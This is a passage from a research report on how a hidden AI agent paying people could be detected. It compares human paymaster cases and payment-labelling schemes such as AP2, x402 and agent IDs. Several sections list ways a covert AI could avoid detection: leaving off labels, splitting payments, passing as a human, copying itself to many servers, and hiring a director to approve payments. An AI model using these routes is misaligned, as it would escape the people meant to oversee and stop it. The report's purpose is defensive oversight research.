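Investigators can also find a paymaster by posing as a worker. Some participants in RUSI's workshop had contacted recruiters undercover on Telegram. The recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or basic personal details, and didn't verify them before offering a list of tasks. Investigators could similarly apply for jobs on gig platforms, which might be a cheap way to study AI payers. This would reveal less about the payer when the task looks harmless, such as photographing a shopfront, than when it is plainly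 criminal, such as burning a warehouse.

Banks might still catch sabotage payments if they knew what to look for. An opinion piece in AML Intelligence (2026) criticizes governments for giving banks no alerts or descriptions of typical sabotage payments, though they provide these for terrorist financing. It also says some payments went through the accounts of people with no obvious criminal profile. Without guidance, a bank would probably ignore a transfer of a few hundred euros.

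### Money mules

Money mules are the best case for financial monitoring. A recruiter offers people a cut for receiving money and passing it on, and may present this as an ordinary job. Europol, the EU police agency, runs a campaign against mules with police forces and banks, called the European Money Mule Action. It reported that the 2023 round identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, with 1,013 arrests and €32 million in prevented losses. The 2022 round identified 8,755 mules and 222 recruiters.

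Victims' complaints often lead banks straight to a mule's account, and banks have seen enough confirmed mules to train detectors on them. In the trial described earlier, 89% of one system's alerts about mules were correct.

The counterpart of a covert AI payer is the recruiter. Police identified one recruiter for every 23 money mules in 2023 and one for every 39 in 2022. This doesn't prove that recruiters are harder to catch, since one recruiter may hire dozens of mules. But a bank that finds a mule has found only a worker's account, and police may need the mule's messages to identify the recruiter. Mules don't always get caught either. RUSI's workshop heard of mules handing over tens of thousands of dollars in daylight at informal cryptocurrency exchange desks, without identity checks.

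### Which signal came first

The table sorts the best-documented cases by what is known to have come first. "Unclear" means the accounts discussed here don't show what came first.

| First signal | Case | People paid | Pay and route | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial alert or fraud complaint | Money mules, 2023 | 10,759 | A cut of money passing through their bank accounts | Unclear |
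| Employer's security team | Amazon's remote worker | 1 | Wages, forwarded by the host | Unclear |
| Tip from a victim | Impostor in the Didenko case | 1 | Relocation bonus on a prepaid card | Weeks |
| Arrest after the act | London warehouse fire | At least 4 | Unclear | Fire noticed at once, paymaster later |
| Probably arrest after the act | Broker wallet | 3 | About $1,000 each in USDT | Unclear |
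| Police or intelligence work | Parcels for Bucharest | 3 suspects | Unclear | Before the attack |
| Unclear | Chapman | 1 host, 2 assistants | $176,850 in fees to the host, whose bank accounts also took in wages | About 3 years |
| Unclear | Didenko's hosts | Hosts at 3 or more sites | Often $100 at a time, by money transmitter | About 6 years |

The mules' case is the only one in which a financial signal clearly came first, and the mules were moving stolen money. For the invented payers, the most worrying comparison is with Didenko's hosts. Didenko sent them small, regular sums for work that looked harmless, through a regulated firm that held both his account and theirs, and he kept paying one of them for about ten months.

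### Proving it afterwards

Payment records became much more useful once investigators knew whose to ask for. On September 24, 2019, Didenko quoted a customer $170 to set up a freelance account and gave an email address for the payment. That day, his account with a money transmitter received $170 from an account in China. The message and the transfer together are good evidence of a sale, though neither would have been enough alone. Investigators then found that the customer's known accounts had sent Didenko 148 payments, totalling $23,773, in under three years.

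The same records contain patterns that monitoring software is supposed to catch. In April 2021 Didenko's account received $1,425 and sent the same amount to an account in Russia that day. In September it did the same with $1,876 and $1,992, sending the money to Bosnia and Herzegovina. A rule that flags money sent on soon after it arrives might have caught these payments, but it might also have caught thousands of innocent ones. Booth could interpret Didenko's payments easily because he had a warrant for the messages.

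Records held by other people are also hard to destroy. Chapman deleted about ten Skype conversations when she learned the FBI was raiding her home, but she could not delete her bank's records or her clients' employment files. According to CNN, business records linked three jobs held by North Koreans to computers in her house. Prosecutors put the scheme's revenue at $6.8 million when they charged her in May 2024 and at more than $17 million by her sentencing.

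In sabotage cases, payment records could show that separate crimes belong to one campaign. RUSI points out that prosecutors often charge a recruit only with the visible offence, such as a minor arson. Evidence that one wallet paid for fires in three countries would suggest that such a charge seriously understates the crime.

If the covert payer were an AI, the records could similarly connect 600 small errands to one account and give investigators a list of witnesses. The records would not prove that software had chosen the errands or that no human had approved them. To prove that, investigators would need the AI's own logs, which might be on a rented server or with the company that runs the model.

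### How far the comparison holds

Several signals that exposed human paymasters would be missing if the paymaster were an AI. Intelligence agencies were already watching North Korea and Russia because one is under sanctions and the other is at war, and the State Department was offering rewards for information on North Korean finances. An AI that hired couriers for its own business would attract no such attention. If it set only lawful tasks, there would be no arson to investigate, and if it used its own company with a willing director, nobody would receive an unexpected laptop or tax bill. It could also avoid angering its workers by paying them on time, which Russian handlers often fail to do.

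An AI system's workers might also know less about each other, because a person who photographs a shopfront for $25 usually works alone. By contrast, about 90% of the perpetrators in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. Each extra participant might talk, or the police might search their phone.

An AI that took remote jobs to earn the money it paid people would face some of the same checks as the North Koreans. Employers might ask it to appear on video, give fingerprints or accept a laptop, and it would have to hire people to help with these tasks. But Amazon's keystroke test might not catch an AI running on a server close to the employer's. According to Gerut, the North Koreans already use AI to manage a dozen or more false personas at a time, so an AI could use the same method.

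The AI would also lack some of the paymasters' advantages, above all a safe haven. The Insider's *Russian agents plotted assassinations in U.S. and Europe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States charged five people with working for a Russian intelligence network that planned murders in Europe and America. Two of them are a former Russian intelligence colonel and his son, an officer in Russia's security service, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuri Khrameev* (2026). As long as they stay in Russia, US police can't arrest them, and the network may be able to carry on. An AI, however, could lose its servers the same day its hosting company learns about it. Losing them would matter less if the AI had copied itself to many providers, as in METR's analysis of escaped agents.

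Human paymasters also have people they can trust, or at least know. Didenko had a technical manager called Simon and a finance manager called Denys. The Russian network used a well-connected Cuban living in Russia to coordinate attacks. A covert AI would have to fill such roles with strangers, who could learn enough to expose it, or do the work itself. This may not be a decisive weakness, since Chapman was a stranger whom the scheme recruited with a message on LinkedIn, and she kept working for three years.

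A covert AI payer would probably be harder to discover from the tasks it sets than these human paymasters were, but easier to stop once identified. The first sign of its existence therefore matters even more, and these cases give little reason to expect that sign to come from an ordinary wage payment.

### The schemes nobody found

These are only the schemes that somebody discovered. If most hidden paymasters are never caught, the known ones may have been unusually careless or ordered unusually conspicuous work.

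The sabotage figures show some of the undercount. When ICCT and GLOBSEC updated their list, they added 29 incidents from the period their first report had covered, raising the total for that period by 26%, from 110 to 139, in well under a year. ICCT explains that many incidents become public only when an investigation ends, so police may have known about some of them much earlier. It also notes that German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified who was responsible. ICCT's own list has 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the number is unknown.

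These additions are all acts that left damage, a suspect or a foiled plot. A handler who paid 50 people to photograph railway stations and never used the photographs might not appear in anyone's data. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 paymasters ordered arson and 100 ordered only lawful errands, and that investigators caught 60 of the first group and 3 of the second. The record would contain 63 paymasters, 95% of them linked to arson. A reader might conclude that hidden paymasters nearly always order crimes and that the crimes give them away.

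The bias could also run the other way, so that the public record understates how often financial monitoring works. A bank may have closed a paymaster's account after a month, and the scheme may have collapsed without police or journalists ever hearing of it. Banks could help settle this by reviewing the accounts they closed for unexplained payments to many people and asking a sample of the recipients what they had been hired to do.

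## Proposals to label and limit payments made by AI agents

A card payment or bank transfer made by an AI usually looks like one made by a person. Several payment companies now offer ways to label agents' payments, and some researchers want to use such labels to restrict what agents can do with money. Labels would help most with agents that work for a known operator, and less with a covert AI payer that has its own account, because it would have a strong incentive not to label its payments.

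### Why payments might be a good point of control

Many proposals for regulating AI focus on the advanced chips that companies need to train large models. In the post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton explains that chips suit this purpose because governments can count them, detect them and deny people access to them, and because only a few firms make them.

Denton argues that financial activity is also quantifiable, concentrated, detectable and excludable. Payments come in amounts that a regulator can measure and cap. They pass through a few large networks, such as Visa, Stripe and the bank messaging system SWIFT, which can detect and block each payment. Sanctions already work this way. Money also makes an agent more capable, because the agent can use it to rent computers, buy advertising or hire a person for a step it can't do itself. If agents come to depend on these networks,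 cutting off their access could work as a kill switch.

The comparison with chips is weakest on detection. A bank can easily detect a $25 charge, but not that an agent made it, so it wouldn't know whose access to withdraw. Denton's plan therefore needs some way to tell agents' payments from people's. It would create a two-tier financial system, in which people keep their present freedom and agents face extra controls. Denton lists five options (the examples here are illustrative):

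| Option | Example for an agent that hires people | How a covert AI payer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of wallets that agents control | The owner gives a regulator the wallet's address and a contact name | Not register |
| Tighter management of the interfaces agents use | A payment firm opens its API only to approved agents | Use the ordinary website |
| Limits on purpose, number of payments or value | No more than $500 a day, or no hiring at all | Split payments among accounts |
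| Flagging and escalation of unusual agent activity | A person reviews an agent's first payment to a gig platform | Pass as a human customer |
| Powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations | Card networks refuse all agents' payments during an emergency | Pass as a human customer |

Denton calls this approach "reversible unhobbling", because governments could relax the controls if agents turned out to be safer than feared. Denton does not settle who would run the controls. A central bank might hold the emergency powers, a consumer regulator might keep the register of wallets, and industry standards might cover the interfaces, or one new authority could do all of this.

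Marino and Juels propose that developers test an agent for harmful behaviour before giving it cryptocurrency, limit its spending, and use a wallet that needs a second signature for each payment, possibly from another AI that the developers trust. Marino and Juels also want kill switches for smart contracts that agents create, closer monitoring of known agents' addresses, and software that looks for patterns typical of agents. When a payment looks unusual, a stablecoin issuer could demand evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app.

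Spending limits and second signatures work only if a developer sets up the wallet. Marino and Juels point out that an agent might learn to use cryptocurrency without anyone giving it access, and such an agent could create a wallet without either safeguard. Only outside monitoring and the issuer's checks would then apply.

### Giving each agent an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system (roughly, one user's session with it). The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the name of the company running the system or a record of past incidents. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a similar identifier that would link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the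 organisation that runs it for users).

An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient or forge one in another organisation's name, and encryption and digital signatures guard against both fairly well. Someone could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and to prevent this the deployer has to tie the ID to the agent's output. IDs could also record which agent created which, so if an agent started 50 copies of itself to hire people in 50 cities, an investigator could trace them all to the original.

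The paper suggests that IDs are most warranted where an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people, and an agent that hires someone does both. It recommends limited experiments. For example, a payment service might slow down agents that show no ID but should still let them use it.

A company such as OpenAI could issue IDs for the agents it runs. An AI that has copied itself to a rented server has no such company to vouch for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of separate channels for agents' traffic, where websites could require an ID. It leaves open when an ID should identify the agent's user. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such frameworks were still at an early stage in November 2025, and it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale.

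### What the payment companies sign

Online shops want to let in shopping agents that bring customers while keeping out malicious bots. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use digital signatures to tell the two apart. The agent's developer registers the agent with the card network and holds a secret key. The network publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the agent's signatures.

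In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen explain how their company Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks these signatures for merchants. An agent's signed request to a shop includes the time, an expiry time, a single-use code, and a tag showing whether the request is for browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the public key, checks that the request is current and isn't a copy of an earlier one, then verifies the signature. Merchants can also do these checks themselves, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes.

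A valid signature shows which registered agent sent the request, but not whether anyone approved this purchase. A Visa agent can also send data showing whether its user already has an account with the shop, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The card networks can link the payment to a cardholder.

Mastercard's "agentic tokens" stand in for the card number and let everyone handling the payment recognise that an agent is involved (Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). A merchant can also receive the contents of the basket and the customer's spending limit. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of who authorised the agent, what they told it to do and what it then did with the merchant (Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

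This record of permission matters more for finding covert AI payers than the agent's name does. If an authorised shop agent hired a courier without its operator's knowledge, the agent's signature would still be valid, but no instruction from the operator would cover the courier.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also centres on permission. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two signed "mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. If the user is present, they sign both after seeing the final purchase. Otherwise they sign limits in advance, and the agent signs the final mandates with its own key. The user must consent on a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, that no language model controls.

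x402 is much simpler. Coinbase developed it so that software could pay for data or computing as part of an ordinary web request. The server replies with a price, and the buyer signs a stablecoin transfer. A firm called a facilitator usually checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The signed fields in Avalanche's documentation are two wallet addresses, an amount, a time window and a single-use number, with nothing about a person or an agent. The buyer may be an agent, an ordinary program or an app that a person operates, and needs only a crypto wallet, according to Cloudflare. Some facilitators do more. Circle's service screens both parties before it submits the payment, but an address that nobody has reported would presumably pass.

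| | Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent Pay | AP2 | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone signs | The agent's request to a shop | The request, with Verifiable Intent as a record of instructions | The purchase and the payment | A stablecoin transfer |
| Who signs | The registered agent | The registered agent; the record adds proof of the cardholder's permission | The user, or the agent within limits the user signed | Whoever holds the wallet's key |
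| Who checks | The merchant or a firm such as Cloudflare | The same, and Mastercard for the token | The merchant, the firm supplying the payment details and sometimes the card network | Usually a facilitator |
| Responsible person | The cardholder, through Visa | The cardholder | The user who signed | None |
| Main use | Purchases | Purchases | Purchases | Web services |

None of the four proposals was built for wages. A gig platform could act as the merchant, so an agent could put a labelled payment into escrow. For now, the labels offer the least coverage for the company payer, which moves the most money of the invented payers. It sends bank transfers to 400 contractors, and AP2's first version doesn't cover those. According to AP2's overview, that version supports cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers are planned. Fourez mentions business procurement and cross-border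 payments as possible uses of Verifiable Intent.

### One labelled payment, from mandate to settlement

Suppose a market research firm lets an agent buy a photograph of a shopfront through a gig platform that accepts AP2. The firm's manager won't be present when the agent chooses a photographer.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They say that it may hire one photographer through this platform, for no more than $25, before midnight. They also contain the agent's public key.
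2. The manager reads the limits on a trusted surface and signs.
3. The agent chooses a photographer, and the platform sends it a signed description of the job and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this exact job. Each contains a hash of the platform's description, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
5. The firm that holds the card details, and the card network if it takes part, compare the payment mandate with the manager's limits. If everything matches, the agent receives a payment credential.
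6. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandate to the platform, which checks that the job is the one it offered and falls within the limits.
7. The platform's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this job and charges the card. The agent receives receipts for the job and the payment.
8. The card network settles the $25 with the platform's bank in the usual way.

If the manager later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what the manager allowed and what the agent bought, but not whether the manager understood what the photograph was for.

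The label also doesn't reach the photographer's bank. After the photographer sends the picture, the platform pays them in a separate transfer, which AP2 doesn't cover. The bank sees $25 from a gig platform, just as it would without AP2. The platform could tell workers that an agent had ordered the job and give them a reference number to quote in a complaint. An investigator could then start from a worker's report and find the manager who signed.

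AP2 also forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several different purchases. An authorised version of the platform payer that ran 20 errands a day would need two signed open mandates for each errand, or 40 a day, unless it combined similar errands into one job. That is 1,200 a month, and a manager who has to sign that many may stop reading them.

### How many agents use these systems

x402 has the best public figures because its payments appear on blockchains. In October 2026 Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the tracing firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, one of the main blockchains involved. Few of them seem to be AI agents buying things from strangers.

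*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. In 21%, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Facilitators cover the transaction fees, so anyone can inflate the count almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees. They could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, although up to $20.3 million might be genuine.

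In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) finds 198.9 million x402 payments, worth $52.7 million in total, on three blockchains since May 2025. About half the value remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like payments by agents. In 2026 agents moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The platform payer's $15,000 a month would exceed that if it were paid through x402.

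Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume at $15.0 million. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. The card schemes have no public ledger, so outsiders can't count their labelled payments in the same way.

### Standards and official positions

Control of the protocols is moving from single companies to industry bodies. The FIDO Alliance (2026), which sets standards for secure sign-in, announced in April that it would develop common rules for agents' payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. In July a new foundation under the Linux Foundation (2026) took over x402 from Coinbase. Common standards would make it easier for a regulator to require labels later, because merchants wouldn't have to support a different label for each card network.

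Governments and international bodies are still mostly identifying problems. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund in April, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide a payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. An agent may interpret the same user request differently on different days, whereas authorisation has to follow fixed rules. The risks they list include hard-to-trace payments, opaque decisions and uncertain liability. They say that institutions and governance will matter as much as the technology, and they favour building in ways to trace agents' payments. This supports the general idea of labels, but the note proposes much less than Denton's five controls.

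The US House Financial Services Committee discussed payments by AI agents on September 2, 2026. Heath Tarbert of the stablecoin issuer Circle said that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Lawmakers asked what identity controls such payments would need.

### What if a covert AI doesn't label itself?

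The obvious objection is that a covert AI payer would leave the label off. RentAHuman's early job posts illustrate this risk, since even those that arrived through channels meant for software had the type "human".

Supporters of labels can reply that labelling doesn't require the covert AI's cooperation. If honest agents carried labels, unlabelled automation would stand out, and investigators could ignore most authorised AI payers, which would otherwise be too many to check. Whether this works depends on how many honest agents comply and how well a monitor can recognise automation without a label.

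Take the earlier example of 10 million business accounts, 10 of them belonging to covert AI payers and 100,000 to authorised ones. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of the AI payers without labels, and that a share *f* of the other 9.9 million accounts look automated by mistake. If a share *c* of authorised payers carry valid labels, the number of alerts is:

8 + 80,000 × (1 − *c*) + 9.9 million × *f*

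The 8 are covert AI payers, and all the other alerts are false. The table shows how many alerts an investigator would have to check for each correct one:

| Authorised AI payers with labels | *f* = 1 in 1,000 | *f* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,200 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6,200 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1,300 | 110 |
| All | 1,200 | 13 |

With the cruder detector, labels reduce the work by about nine-tenths, but most of the remaining false alerts are then human-run businesses mistaken for AI agents, so further compliance hardly helps. With the better detector, raising compliance from 90% to 99% helps a great deal. One correct alert in 13 would be excellent by banking standards, but reaching that rate requires that every honest agent comply and that the detector hardly ever mistake a person for a machine.

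The example also uses the same 80% chance of detection for covert and honest payers, which probably overstates how often covert payers would be caught. An honest agent whose owner forgot to register it has no reason to hide, while a covert one could pay at irregular times and vary the amounts. If the better detector caught only 20% of covert payers, then at 99% compliance it would produce about 900 alerts and find two covert payers among them.

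### Recognising automation without a label

The studies of x402 give little reason to expect such a good detector. Hodge explains that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave the same record on a blockchain. The estimates of 0.6% and 7.5% differ more than twelvefold because they rest on different assumptions about how agents behave. Both count a payer as a possible agent only if its payments vary in size, so the platform payer, which always pays $25, would look like a script.

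Ling and colleagues had similar trouble separating genuine payments from manufactured ones. Regular timing, round amounts and high volume are often signs of fake trading elsewhere, but honest agents also pay in these ways. Finding that one wallet funds many others doesn't help much either, because companies that manage wallets for customers' agents do the same. They got the best results by checking whether money ended up with someone outside the payer's control. The stablecoin payer would easily pass this test, because its 2,000 workers are real strangers who keep their wages.

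Ordinary business software can also cause false alarms, because many firms use it to schedule payroll after a person has chosen everyone on it. Suppose that a fifth of the 9.9 million human-run accounts used such software, and that the detector couldn't distinguish it from an AI. The detector would then raise about 1.6 million false alarms, even if every authorised agent carried a label. To avoid them, it has to recognise software that *decides* whom to pay, but a payment record contains little evidence of whether software or a person made that decision.

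Gig platforms have a better chance of enforcing an ID requirement, because they can control how software reaches them. A platform could refuse any job sent through its API without a valid ID. A covert AI would then have to use the website and imitate a person, which capable agents can already do to some extent, or obtain an ID under someone else's name. The requirement wouldn't stop a careful AI, but it would remove the easiest route and give the platform a smaller group to examine.

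Most agents don't label themselves voluntarily. Hodge found that most agents using x402 had not declared an owner in a public registry. Card networks can offer an incentive to register, since Cloudflare plans a setting that lets registered agents through a website's usual bot defences. Chan and colleagues point out that websites widely adopted encrypted connections without central enforcement, after browsers and search engines encouraged them to. Labels could spread among shopping agents in the same way, but nobody yet has a comparable reason to label a bank transfer to a contractor.

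### Privacy, cost and exclusion

A label can expose the person behind the agent. If a public register linked wallets to names, anyone could read the owner's whole payment history on the blockchain, including payments made before registration. A private register would avoid this but would attract thieves. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different people, so that a merchant might see that an agent has a responsible user, while only the authorities could learn the user's name. They warn that it is hard to stop people who learn a name from passing it on.

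AP2 and Verifiable Intent also limit disclosure. A merchant can confirm that an agent may spend $25 on a photograph without seeing the rest of the agent's budget. But an investigator looking for a plan spread over many errands would want to see them together, so privacy rules would hide some of the data most useful for detection.

Registration could exclude lawful users as well. Visa and Mastercard decide which agents enter their directories, so if shops block other automated traffic, the two companies gain a good deal of power over who can use an agent. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home might not be able to register it, even if they depend on it because of a disability. This is one reason to slow down unidentified agents instead of banning them, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But a speed limit would barely affect the platform payer, which makes only 20 payments a day.

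The direct cost to merchants may be small. Mastercard says its basic version requires no new code from them, because firms such as Cloudflare can do the checking. Managers' time would probably cost more. Spending one minute on each of the platform payer's 600 errands would take a manager ten hours a month, and spending five minutes on each of the company payer's 400 contractors would take 33 hours. A covert AI payer without labels would avoid these costs, so strict rules might make compliant agents less competitive and discourage their owners from registering.

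### When a person approves a batch

Suppose a company's software chooses 400 contractors and a human director presses "approve" once a month. A rule that covers only payments made without a human at the moment of paying would miss these, because a person started them. If the rule instead covered every payment in which software played a part, ordinary payrolls would also carry the label, and it would do little to identify payments made by AI agents.

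AP2 doesn't settle this. When the user is present, it requires their signature on the final purchase, and the director could sign for each batch. Even if the director were a stranger whom a covert AI had hired, the signature would be genuine, and the payment would carry a valid label naming a responsible person who has never directed the AI. Marino and Juels foresee a related problem, that an agent might deceive people into giving approval without scrutiny.

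Recording the choice and the approval separately would help. The label could show that software selected the contractors, that the director approved all 400 at once, and how long the director had the list open. Forty seconds would be a tenth of a second per contractor, which is too short for a review. A careful AI could tell the director to wait an hour before approving, so the time is useful evidence only when it is very short. A bank would learn more by phoning the director and asking what some of the contractors do.

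### Flagging, caps and prior approval

Flagging is the least disruptive response. The payment goes ahead and someone reviews it later, so honest agents lose little time. It suits long-running activity such as the company payer's payroll, where a reviewer may have months to notice a problem. It works poorly against a single dangerous errand, which may be over before anyone reads the alert. Reviewers also need thresholds that fit agents. Hodge points out that agents' payments tend to fall below most limits on value but exceed most limits on count, so neither kind of limit suits them.

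Caps act immediately and limit how much an agent can spend before someone notices, but the amount spent is a crude measure of danger. A cap of $500 a day would not affect the platform payer, whose 20 errands at $25 each total exactly $500. The company payer would need about 80 accounts to keep paying $1.2 million a month, while an honest call centre using the same software would have to apply for an exemption. The stablecoin payer would need 14 wallets, which it could create for free unless someone enforced registration.

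Limits on what an agent can pay for fit the problem better. An operator who wants an agent to order stock could give it a card that doesn't work on gig platforms or at payroll firms. The agent could still try to get around the restriction, for example by asking a supplier to send a courier, but it couldn't openly hire strangers with the operator's money.

Of the three measures, only prior approval requires a person's permission before the money moves. Denton describes a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A $50 cap would have allowed the purchase, and a flag would have arrived after it. A confirmation screen that the agent couldn't bypass would have stopped it. But people who see too many such screens stop reading them, so requiring approval for each new kind of job would probably work better than requiring it for every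 payment. The manager in the earlier example could approve photographs of shopfronts once, and the agent would have to ask again before paying someone to collect a parcel.

Requiring approval for payments by labelled agents would work well for an operator who wants to keep an agent under control. An AI with its own account would face the same requirement only if its bank or platform also applied it to customers not labelled as AI agents, and even then a director hired by the AI could give the approval.
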